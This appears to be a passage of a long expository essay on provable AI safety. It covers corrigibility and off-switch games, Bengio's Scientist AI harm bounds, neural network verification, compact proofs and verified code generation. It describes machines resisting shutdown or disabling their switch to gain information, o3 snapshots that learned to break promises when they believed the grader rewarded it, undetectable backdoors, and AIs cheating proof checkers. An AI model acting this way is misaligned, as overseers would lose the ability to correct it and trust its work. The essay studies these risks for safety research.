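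Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues made a similar objection in *Corrigibility* (2015), before anyone had published the assistance game. They call an AI "corrigible" if it cooperates with attempts to correct it. Suppose programmers tell a machine to maximize people's internal satisfaction, but leave it uncertain about what provides it. The machine has reason to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, and to resist anyone who tries to stop it drugging people. Its uncertainty doesn't remove that reason to resist, because the programmers' mistake is in the goal itself, which the machine isn't uncertain about.

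They also set out what they wanted from a shutdown button. The machine should obey it, not try to prevent or cause its use, build only successors that also obey it, and otherwise pursue its normal objective. They knew of no utility function that met all these conditions.

Russell replied to this line of argument in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, reported in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He argues that a machine can become certain of a terrible objective only if its prior ruled out everything better, so designers should start from a broad prior that doesn't. He adds that if the prior excludes the true objective but includes one that delivers 99.9% of its value, people would still probably do far better than they would on their own. He also thinks that specifying how to learn human values is much easier than specifying the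 values themselves, just as a method for finding square roots is easier to write down than the square root of a trillion-digit number.

The square-root comparison is only partly fair, because a square root has a definition against which one can prove the method correct, and nobody has a comparable definition of human values. Carey also argues that a prior broad enough to include everything that might matter would be computationally intractable, so designers would have to rely on shortcuts and get those right.

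Carey suggests a small, simple shutdown module whose code engineers could rigorously verify, and that would work even if much of the rest of the system were wrong. The trusted base would then no longer have to include the whole prior and reward function. But the rest of the system would still need to have no incentive to disable the module, and Carey's examples show how hard that is to arrange.

### When the machine has nothing left to learn

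In the off-switch game, the machine can learn about *U* only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. If the machine had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

In the earlier example, suppose the human errs 10% of the time, so that deferring is worth 6 − 1.4 = 4.6. Suppose the machine could instead disable its switch and read the human's private messages to find out for certain whether the action is good, and that this would lower its payoff by 1. That option would be worth 6 − 1 = 5, so the machine would disable the switch.

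Yudkowsky makes this the main objection and calls it "fully updated deference". A machine that is uncertain about human values will collect evidence until more isn't worth collecting, and then act on its best estimate. Since it can foresee that point, it has a reason to protect itself from shutdown now. People may be happy with the result if its method of inferring values is sound, but if the method is flawed, the machine will end up pursuing the wrong thing, and its initial uncertainty will not have helped anyone stop it.

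Russell answers that a machine which only wants to keep observing does no harm if observing is guaranteed to be harmless, and that if it isn't, the machine should ask first. This works while the machine believes it might still learn something from the human's answer. Yudkowsky is concerned with what happens once the machine stops believing this, when the off-switch theorem gives no guarantee. The blog post identifies the crux of their disagreement as whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that nothing can correct. That depends on the machine's prior and learning rule, which the theorem assumes are right.

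Designers can't solve this by keeping the machine very uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes the machine less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

A machine can also remain uncertain about a person's goal for unhelpful reasons. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that when the same action is optimal for two goals, a machine watching a person who acts as if alone may not learn for certain which goal is the true one, however rational the person is. For example, if boiling a kettle is the best first step towards both tea and coffee, seeing someone do it doesn't show which drink they want.

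### A solver that only approximates

The theorem also assumes that the machine calculates expected values correctly and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Neth notes that exact updating is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. The incentive to learn from people rests on a general theorem that free information never hurts, and approximate updating isn't enough for that theorem to hold. If a machine gives any probability to updating incorrectly, it does better in some situations by refusing free information.

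Assistance games are also hard to solve, even though the machine only has to track its belief. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the work by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the human is rational, which made it possible to solve larger games. But someone still has to write down every state, action and possible reward, and nobody can do that for a general-purpose assistant.

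Neth presents the difficulty as a dilemma. Strong assumptions about an agent allow interesting proofs that may not apply to any real AI, while weak assumptions apply widely but prove little. Designers can still use the off-switch theorem's result that a machine has less reason to resist human intervention if it treats that intervention as evidence. But to get a guarantee about an agent from the theorem, they would have to include the prior, the model of human behaviour and the solver in the trusted base, although these are the parts they have least reason to trust.

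### Scientist AI

Bengio wants to avoid giving the AI goals at all. His 2024 blog post, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, starts from the danger of an AI that is confidently wrong about how much harm an action could do. The AI he proposes estimates the probability of harm, and a gatekeeper blocks any action whose estimate is too high. To be cautious, the AI considers every theory of the world that is plausible given the evidence, not just the most likely one.

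*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), which Bengio co-wrote, proves a bound of this kind. Suppose the true theory of the world, *i*\*, is on a list of theories, each with a prior probability *P*(*i*). For any small number δ, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every proposed action:

*P*(harm | true theory) ≤ the largest value, over all theories *i*, of *P*(*i* | data) × *P*(harm | theory *i*) / (δ × *P*(*i*\*))

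Misleading data can lower the probability of the true theory, but there is at most a δ chance that it ever falls below δ times its prior value. If it never does, the expression on the right is at least as large as the true probability of harm when *i* is the true theory. Taking the largest value over all theories can only raise this bound, so the bound can be used without knowing which theory is true.

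The bound is very cautious. Let δ be 0.01 and let the true theory have a prior probability of 0.001, so that the denominator is 0.00001. A theory with a posterior probability of only one in a million that predicts certain harm then raises the bound to 10%. A leading theory that predicts a one-in-100,000 chance of harm raises it to about 100%, which makes it useless. A tighter version drops theories whose posterior probability is very low and takes the highest estimate among the rest. The paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory never leaves this shortlist, provided that the cutoff is below δ × *P*(*i*\*). Someone therefore has to choose the cutoff without knowing which theory is true or what its prior probability was.

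### What convergence promises at a finite time

No computer can carry out this calculation exactly for realistic theories of the world. Bengio plans to train a neural network to approximate it, so that the estimated bound converges to the correct one as the network gets more computation. More data should also help because, as *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* explains, the exact probabilities eventually concentrate on the truth if the observations are independent draws from one fixed process.

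Convergence means that for any margin of error, there is some amount of computation after which the estimate stays within that margin. It doesn't establish how much computation is needed or whether a particular network has had enough. For example, an estimator would still converge if it rated every action as harmless for its first 10^30 training steps and gave the correct bound from then on.

The 2024 theorem is stronger than this because it holds at every time, not only in the limit. But it holds only for the exact probabilities. If a network gives too low a probability to the one theory that predicts a disaster, its output is no longer an upper bound on the harm. Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, acknowledges that a full theory of the world will generally be too large to compute with efficiently, and suggests looking for bounds that need only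 partial explanations. Another open problem is how to turn a safety specification written in ordinary language into an event whose probability the AI can estimate.

A guarantee today would require a proved limit on the network's error, such as a proof that it never understates the bound by more than a factor of two over a stated range of actions. Such a proof would be an agent guarantee about the network that estimates the harm. The gatekeeper has the same weakness as a trained verifier in an interactive proof, because its soundness depends on what a neural network will do.

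### The 2025 and 2026 versions

Bengio's later work puts more weight on keeping the predictor from developing its own goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a Scientist AI that combines a world model, which generates theories to explain data, with a system that uses those theories to work out the probability of an answer to a question. Its only "actions" are probabilistic answers. *The Scientist AI*, an overview from Bengio's research organization LawZero, divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the ways a system can affect the world). The design aims for high intelligence while limiting the other two. The 2025 paper also considers how agency might emerge despite the design.

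*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio et al., 2026) presents the most developed argument, which concerns a network trained to estimate the probability that statements in ordinary language are true. The argument relies on consequence invariance, which means that the training signal does not depend on what a prediction causes once someone uses it. For example, if developers score a bank-failure forecasting system on what happens after they publish its forecasts, it might learn that forecasting a failure can cause one and so improve its score. Training does not reward it for steering events if they score it only on outcomes that its forecasts can't affect.

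A second ingredient, which LawZero calls contextualization, separates facts from people's statements about them. The training data might record "the company wrote that its product is safe" rather than "the product is safe". LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that this keeps the predictor from learning to imitate the deceptive or self-preserving behaviour in human writing.

LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. The case covers the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. Honest mistakes matter if the predictor is used as a gatekeeper, because an honest underestimate of an action's risk can let harm through just as a dishonest one would. The exclusion of agents may matter soon, since Bengio argued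 in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin that developers can turn the predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the approach would be as reliable in practice, and think it may arrive too late to matter.

### From the theorem to the trained network

Russell's theorems assume that the machine's payoff is the human's reward. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and developers don't write objectives into them. They score a network's outputs and adjust its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Yudkowsky argued in the exchange with Russell that nobody knows how to make a network trained this way pursue a chosen goal in the outside world. Russell replied that this is true only of deep learning, and that future systems might combine it with methods that are easier to program.

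Training can reward the right behaviour and still instil the wrong objective. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, cites a game-playing agent that earned a reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right. A language model might similarly learn to do whatever it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can distinguish such a "reward-seeker" from a model with the intended objective by observing its behaviour.

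The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), separates the two possibilities by changing what a model believes. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy read that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other read the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. If the model acts on what it believes the grader prefers, the two copies should behave differently. The researchers used training instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognize a test.

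They applied the method to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. An early snapshot broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded task completion, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the snapshots increasingly followed what they believed the grader rewarded on matters such as quotation marks, while their responses to conflicts between other authorities changed much less. The researchers also tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. Its beliefs about what the grader rewarded shifted its behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and by 86 points in a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests.

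The strength of the trend varied between evaluations, and the snapshots were not the model OpenAI released. Safety training might have changed the results. Højmark and colleagues doubt it would reliably remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward scores as well as one with the intended objective, so training would not penalize it. The off-switch theorem's premise is false for such a model, which would defer to a human when it predicted that the grader would reward deference.

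A trait can spread through training even if nobody rewards it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this process with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In the equation's simplest form, a trait becomes more common in proportion to its covariance with success. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts involve reasoning about the grader, and these succeed 60% of the time while other attempts succeed 50% of the time. If each round of training reweights attempts by their success rate, the share rises to 23% after one round, 61% after ten and 91% after twenty. Real training is more complicated, but Soubki and colleagues found that their estimates closely tracked how traits changed in language models. *Physics of RL* uses a similar toy model to study when reward-seeking should emerge.

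Højmark and colleagues expect further training to make reward-seeking more common, because tracking the grader's preferences scores well in many environments. Working out what the grader wants helps with both spreadsheets and chess problems, so training on either can reinforce it, while chess problems don't reinforce a trick that helps only with spreadsheets. This is a problem for developers, who might hope that varied training would teach a model what they really want. The mathematical models show how a trait can spread, but they don't establish which objective a particular network has acquired. They therefore can't support a proof that depends on knowing the objective, which is a reason to try proving things about the trained weights directly.

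## Proving properties of a trained neural network

Once training has finished, a neural network is a fixed mathematical function. Its developers may not know what objective it has acquired, but they know every weight (learned number) and every operation in it. In principle, they can therefore prove facts about its outputs without a theory of how training works. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the usual task as showing that no input in a given set leads to an unsafe output. A successful proof provides an agent guarantee for the network that covers that set of inputs.

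### Interval bounds by hand

Many networks alternate between weighted sums and a simple function called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero: ReLU(*t*) = max(0, *t*). Here is a network with two inputs, two ReLUs and two outputs:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*a* + *b*)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*a* − *b*)

*y* = (*h*₁ + *h*₂) / 2

*z* = (*h*₁ − *h*₂) / 2

Suppose *a* can be anything from 4 to 5, *b* can be anything from 1 to 2, and engineers want to prove that *y* stays below 6. The simplest method carries ranges through the network one step at a time:

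1. The sum *a* + *b* lies between 4 + 1 = 5 and 5 + 2 = 7. The whole range is positive, so *h*₁ also lies between 5 and 7.
2. The difference *a* − *b* lies between 4 − 2 = 2 and 5 − 1 = 4, so *h*₂ does too.
3. The output *y* therefore lies between (5 + 2) / 2 = 3.5 and (7 + 4) / 2 = 5.5.

This takes a few additions and proves the property for infinitely many inputs. Each range is a sound overapproximation of the values the quantity can take, so the result holds for the real network, as *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains.

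The range is wider than it needs to be. Both ReLUs always receive positive numbers here, so *y* equals *a* and stays between 4 and 5. The method got 5.5 by combining the largest *h*₁, which requires *b* = 2, with the largest *h*₂, which requires *b* = 1.

Extra layers make this worse. Since *z* equals *b*, the network passes both of its inputs on unchanged, and engineers could chain several copies without changing the result. But each copy has to start from the widened ranges that the previous copy produced:

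| Copies in a row | True range of *y* | Range the method can prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 to 5 | 3.5 to 5.5 |
| 2 | 4 to 5 | 2.5 to 6.5 |
| 3 | 4 to 5 | 1 to 8.5 |
| 4 | 4 to 5 | 0 to 12.25 |

With two copies, the method can no longer prove that *y* stays below 6, although this is still true.

### Tighter bounds and what they cost

Better methods track which quantities depend on the same input. We can write *a* as 4.5 + 0.5*e*₁ and *b* as 1.5 + 0.5*e*₂, where *e*₁ and *e*₂ can each be anything from −1 to 1. Then *h*₁ is 6 + 0.5*e*₁ + 0.5*e*₂, and *h*₂ is 3 + 0.5*e*₁ − 0.5*e*₂. The *e*₂ terms cancel in *y*, leaving 4.5 + 0.5*e*₁, which gives the exact range from 4 to 5. A set described this way is a zonotope, and it passes through weighted sums with no loss of precision.

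The analysis loses precision at a ReLU only when the input could be either positive or negative. The ReLU's graph then bends within the input range, so the tool has to use a straight line plus an error term large enough to cover the difference. These errors also build up with depth, though usually more slowly than with plain intervals.

A tool can remove the error by splitting the problem into one case where the ReLU's input is positive and one where it is not. Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 undecided ReLUs could need 2^300 cases, more than 10^90. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that the general problem is NP-hard and that tools for large networks therefore usually rely on methods that are sound but sometimes give no answer. The strongest tools compute bounds quickly on graphics processors and split only where splitting seems likely to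 help.

### What current tools can prove

Researchers most often prove a property called local robustness. For example, a network that classifies an image as a truck is robust around that image if it gives the same label to every image that differs from it by at most 1/255 of the brightness scale at each pixel. A proof of this covers a vast number of images, but they all look the same to a person, and the proof doesn't establish how the network classifies other trucks.

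Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the latest annual comparison of verification tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. The problems varied widely:

| Task | Weights in the network | What the tool has to prove |
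| --- | --- | --- |
| Advising aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | The advice meets a stated condition throughout a range of flight situations |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence stay in the same class |
| Classifying small images with a vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | Small pixel changes do not alter the class |
| Classifying photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | Changes to between one and all of the pixels do not alter the class |

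The 94% success rate is impressive but easy to misread, because the participants vote on which problems enter the main track, and nearly a third of those problems concern the small sentence classifiers. The vision transformers have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of their test images correctly, because their designers kept them small enough to verify.

Relying on these results also means trusting the tools, since the competition does not yet require a proof certificate when a tool reports that a property holds. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so relying on its results means trusting a program that an AI wrote. Certificates, which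 the organizers name as a long-term goal, would let a small checker confirm the results instead.

### The distance to "never deceives"

A proof that a language model never deceives anyone would need a formal definition of deception. Whether a sentence is deceptive depends on what is true, what information the model has and what the reader will conclude, and none of these appears in the model's inputs and outputs alone. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) verify the software through which an AI agent acts, and they say their method cannot prove truthfulness or non-deception. They also argue that no method applied to the AI itself can guarantee a property in every scenario. Their comparison omits the proofs described here, which do cover every input in a range, but nobody has such a proof for a property like honesty.

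The range of inputs is a further problem. A prompt of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can take 10^5,000 forms. These prompts don't cluster neatly around a few examples as slightly altered images do, because changing "now" to "not" can reverse an instruction's meaning.

The competition's two sentence classifiers show one way around this. One of them detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which is treated as a point in 30-dimensional space. Researchers then generate rewordings of a sentence, find the smallest box that contains all their points, and use the tool to prove that the classifier treats every point in the box alike. The proof covers the classifier but not the language model that produces the numbers, and a rewording that the researchers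 didn't generate may fall outside the box.

### Bounds for language models

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to parts of real language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to prove that findings about attention in GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, still hold when the numbers inside the model change slightly. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words in a text. For very small changes in the second of GPT-2's 12 layers, a new method certified 47.9% of the cases, while the established method CROWN certified 0.2%. These results apply to single layers and don't establish limits on what the whole model can write.

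*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) reached much larger models by instead computing bounds on the probability that the response to one fixed prompt will be acceptable. A separate program, the oracle, determines whether a response is acceptable, for example by searching it for known private email addresses.

A language model writes one token at a time, and each run gives the probability of every possible next token. BEAVER starts with an empty response and repeatedly picks the most probable unresolved text. If the text is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probability of each possible next token. If the text is complete, the oracle accepts or rejects it. Suppose the accepted responses so far have a total probability of 65%, the rejected ones 15%, and the unresolved texts 20%. The true probability of an acceptable response then lies between 65% and 85%. These bounds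 are valid no matter when the search stops. Wadhwa and colleagues proved that no other search order resolves every text above a given probability with fewer runs of the model.

BEAVER tested five models with between 4 billion and 70 billion weights, using prompts that included instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour. It classed a prompt as safe if the model assigned at least 90% of the probability to acceptable responses, and as risky otherwise. On 300 programming prompts, BEAVER proved that the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, was safe on 25 and risky on 155, and left 120 undecided. Each prompt took about two minutes. On a test of toxic language, BEAVER proved that the same model was risky on 279 of 300 prompts, compared with 34 for a method that sampled responses at random.

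BEAVER is therefore better at exposing unsafe models than at showing that a model is safe. A model rated "safe" may still produce harmful responses up to one time in ten, and the rating covers only one prompt and responses of at most 32 tokens. The number of possible responses grows exponentially with length, so the approach would struggle with a page of text. BEAVER can handle a model with 70 billion weights because it only runs the model and doesn't analyze how the weights work together.

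### Compact proofs

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what algorithm a network has learned by studying its weights and internal activity. Someone who knows the algorithm might be able to prove how the network behaves without trying every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on a task simple enough that the proofs could be compared with brute force.

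The task is to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are about 16.8 million (64^4) possible lists. Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer and about 8,300 weights, from different random starting points. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of lists.

All the models had learned much the same algorithm. They give each number on the list an attention weight, which grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by one. They then copy the number with the largest weight to the output. The researchers used this knowledge to construct 102 ways of proving a lower bound on a model's accuracy, and measured each proof's length by the amount of computation it required.

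| How the proof works | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run the model on every list | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Also use the way attention grows with the size of a number | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared variables | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and its accuracy bound is less than five percentage points lower. It relies on the fact that if a model of this type is right on certain simpler lists made from the same numbers, it must also be right on the full list. Shorter proofs required more knowledge of the model's algorithm and gave weaker bounds.

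Much of the loss has the same cause as in the interval example. When a proof separately bounds two parts of a calculation that depend on the same variable, it allows that variable to have two different values at once. Gross and colleagues' correction first separates out the average effect of the shared variable, which doubles the proved accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

A deeper difficulty comes from "structureless" errors. The learned algorithm describes the model very well, but it leaves small remainders that look like noise. In a real calculation these mostly cancel out, but a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way unless someone can explain why they don't. Simplifying several of the model's matrices separately made the worst-case error orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which left the bound useless.

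Even the better bounds are weaker than the usual agent guarantee because they concern average accuracy. A proof of 95.3% accuracy allows errors on nearly 800,000 lists and doesn't identify which ones.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two follow-up studies and describes a more modest use for the method, grading explanations. If one explanation of a network leads to a shorter proof or tighter bound than another, it probably captures more of what the network does.

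### Are weights too hard to reason about?

Some people who promote formal methods for AI security read the compact-proofs result as roughly negative. If proofs about a toy model take this much computation or guarantee this little, they see little hope for proofs about a state-of-the-art one. *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) makes the broader argument that model weights are completely intractable to reason about. Even a "very small" model has a few billion of them, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Hatfield-Dodds maintains a widely used software-testing library and supports formal verification as one tool among several.

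The evidence since then mostly supports this. The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million weights, and the properties tested are narrow. BEAVER can handle models with billions of weights, but only because it doesn't reason about the weights.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that computers use rounded floating-point numbers, so proofs that treat them as exact real numbers can be irrelevant. This is a real weakness, and Ladner and colleagues had to tighten the competition's rules because the same network can give slightly different results in different software, which matters when an output is close to the limit. But it looks easier to fix than the problem of size, since the third-placed tool, PyRAT, can account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

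The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the compact-proofs work, is developing heuristic explanations, which explain a network's behavior without proving it. They treat quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. Suppose a calculation contains 10,000 small errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. In the worst case they add up to 100, and a proof has to allow for that unless it uses more information about the errors. If the errors are independent, the total will typically be about 1. Gross and colleagues suggest this kind of reasoning as a way to handle structureless errors. ARC hopes to use it to estimate the chance of rare, disastrous outputs and to detect when a model behaves normally for an unusual reason.

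This method sacrifices soundness. If the errors are related, the estimate can be far too low, with no guarantee of a warning. That may be acceptable for errors that arise by accident, but less so where training might have favoured a hidden pattern.

Sanjit Seshia, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has worked with colleagues on proofs about the whole system around a network. Engineers can formally define what it means for a car to stop before it hits something, even though nobody can formally define which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. They can then work out how accurate the vision network has to be for the car to be safe, and focus on situations where its mistakes would affect safety. The result is only as good as the evidence that the network is that accurate, which may still come from testing.

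One of the competition's problems takes a similar approach with a network that uses camera images to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. The problem's designers joined this network to a second one that generates the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading, and two inputs that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network has four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, so a tool can prove statements that relate the aircraft's position to its steering, but the trusted base now includes the claim that the generated images match what the camera would see.

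Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. In certified training, they penalize a network for loose bounds as well as for wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues describe one such network, which classifies 83.5% of a standard set of small images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, a tool can also prove that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel alters the correct answer. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255 classifies 57.2% of the images correctly, with proofs for 35.5%. Ordinary networks classify well over 95% of the same images correctly, so developers give up a lot of accuracy for these proofs. Across six networks trained this way, the winning tool still failed to settle 5% of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each.

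### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor in some kinds of neural network so that no feasible inspection will find it, even if the inspector has all the weights. The trainer can then change the network's answer for almost any input by altering that input slightly, while the network otherwise behaves normally.

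The theorem also limits what can be proved. For these kinds of network, no fast, sound tool can certify more than a negligible share of even the honestly trained ones as robust to small changes. A sound tool would never certify a network with a backdoor, because that network isn't robust. If a fast, sound tool could certify many of the honest networks, running it would be a way to detect backdoors, which contradicts the theorem.

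The result doesn't apply to every type of network, and developers who train their own networks can choose a design that suits verification. But if an untrusted AI trains a network for someone, the AI is in the position of the malicious trainer. The user would do better to insist on a type of network that existing tools can verify, and to reject any network that fails verification.

### How well researchers understand large networks

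Compact proofs depend on good explanations, so their prospects for large models depend partly on progress in interpretability. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding how neural networks work, which had proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. It wants to monitor models' internal activity because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

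Some researchers are more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that people can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of an early image model, and many concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata attributes the lack of interpretable neurons mainly to flaws in the model's design, and reports that fixing them makes 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

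Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers will have a much better basis for proofs, but they will still have to bound the effect of whatever their explanations leave out. Gross and colleagues understood their tiny models well, yet their shorter proofs still lost about 30 percentage points of guaranteed accuracy because of what their explanations left out.

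## Checking code written by an untrusted AI

Engineers can have a network write an ordinary program, then prove things about the program instead of the network's weights. This is the most advanced use of the artifact design, partly because proving that a program computes the right result requires a formal world model that covers only the computer.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) uses "vericoding" to mean having an AI write a program from a formal specification, along with a proof that the program meets the specification. The paper contrasts this with "vibe coding", where a person describes a program in plain language and an AI writes code that may contain bugs.

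### From specification to running program

The procedure has four steps:

1. A person writes a formal specification. It states what the program may assume about its input (the preconditions) and what must be true of its output (the postconditions).
2. The AI writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification.
3. A checker confirms that the proof is valid, and that it proves the original specification for this program.
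4. If the checker accepts, the program may run. If not, the AI gets the error message and tries again, up to a set number of attempts.

The second half of step 3 matters because an AI can cheat without writing an invalid proof. It might replace the postcondition with one that is always true, or insert a command that makes the checker accept a statement without proof. Lean has one such command, "sorry", which programmers use as a placeholder for unfinished proofs. Bursuc and colleagues' software stops the AI from editing the specification and rejects any submission that contains such a command.

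Lean is a large system, but its creator, Leo de Moura, points out that users need to trust only its small kernel. Lean also has several independent kernels, so a cautious user can check a proof with more than one. The verification languages Dafny and Verus instead hand most of the logic to automated solvers, which makes proofs easier to write but requires users to trust a large solver.

### A specification for sorting

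Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of whole numbers. Let *x* be the input list and *y* the output list. An obvious first specification is that the output must be in order:

for all positions *i* < *j* in *y*: *y*ᵢ ≤ *y*ⱼ

A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no elements that could be out of order. The proof takes one line, and a sound checker will accept it.

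The specification also has to connect the output to the input. One could require the two lists to have the same length, or to contain the same values, but neither is enough. What works is to require that *y* be a permutation of *x*, meaning that every number appears equally often in both:

for every number *v*: count(*v*, *y*) = count(*v*, *x*)

Here is how five possible outputs fare when the input is [3, 1, 3]:

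| Output | In order | Same length | Same values | Permutation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [ ] | yes | no | no | no |
| [0, 0, 0] | yes | yes | no | no |
| [1, 3] | yes | no | yes | no |
| [1, 1, 3] | yes | yes | yes | no |
| [1, 3, 3] | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The fourth output is wrong even though it passes all of the first three tests. For every input list, only the correct output is both in order and a permutation of the input, so no program that gives a wrong answer can meet the combined specification.

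The AI might submit a program that sets aside the first number, sorts the rest in the same way, and then inserts the first number in front of the first element that is at least as large. The proof must show that inserting a number into an ordered list leaves it in order, and that the new list contains exactly the old numbers plus the inserted one. An empty list is already sorted. If the program sorts every list of some length correctly, these two facts show that it also sorts every list with one more number. By induction, it sorts lists of any length.

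The specification still leaves out some things a user may care about, such as speed. A program that tries every possible arrangement until it finds one in order would pass, even though 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10^18 arrangements. The specification also doesn't determine whether two customers of the same age keep their original order when a list is sorted by age.

### Moving an AI's knowledge into code

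In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro propose using this method for powerful AI in general. They expect that most powerful systems people deploy will not be neural networks. Networks would discover algorithms and knowledge, AI would turn these into programs with proofs, and secure hardware would run only programs with valid proofs. AI could write the code and the proof but not the checker, and people would keep control of the specifications, with help from AI.

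They argue that this need not reduce performance. Neural networks are good at learning because they are differentiable, which means developers can calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the network's score and improve the network step by step. Nobody can search the space of all possible programs this way. But once training has found a good algorithm, a conventional program might run it just as fast as the network does.

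Tegmark and Omohundro describe two ways to extract the algorithm. The first is for the AI to write down what it knows, as a physicist can express the motion of a falling object in a formula. They admit that this may require intelligence at or above the human level, in which case the method could arrive too late. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent AIs can express a larger share of their knowledge as code. He compares cats, which can't code at all, with people, who can write down a modest fraction of what they know, but this analogy isn't evidence about neural networks.

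The second way is for another AI with access to every weight of the trained network to study it and distil the algorithm the network has learned into a program. Tegmark and Omohundro propose a database of test cases for this. For example, researchers could use the sorting algorithm Quicksort to produce training data, train a network on it, and see whether a tool can recover a sorting algorithm from the network alone.

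The small networks that Gross and colleagues trained to find the largest of four numbers show why it is attractive to extract a program from a network and verify the program instead. The best of their shorter proofs about the networks established an average accuracy of 95.3%, while a one-line program that returns the largest number is provably right on all 16.8 million possible lists. The person or AI who extracts such a program doesn't have to understand the network correctly, because the proof is about the program. If they misread the network, the proof would fail and some effort would be wasted.

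This works because "largest" has an exact definition. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that learned systems translate better than any program people know how to write, but nobody has a formal specification of a good translation. An AI could extract a translation program and prove that it never reads memory it shouldn't, but users would still need ordinary testing to find out whether it translates well. A program that captured everything a language model has learned might also be as large and irregular as the model's weights, making it hard to prove much about.

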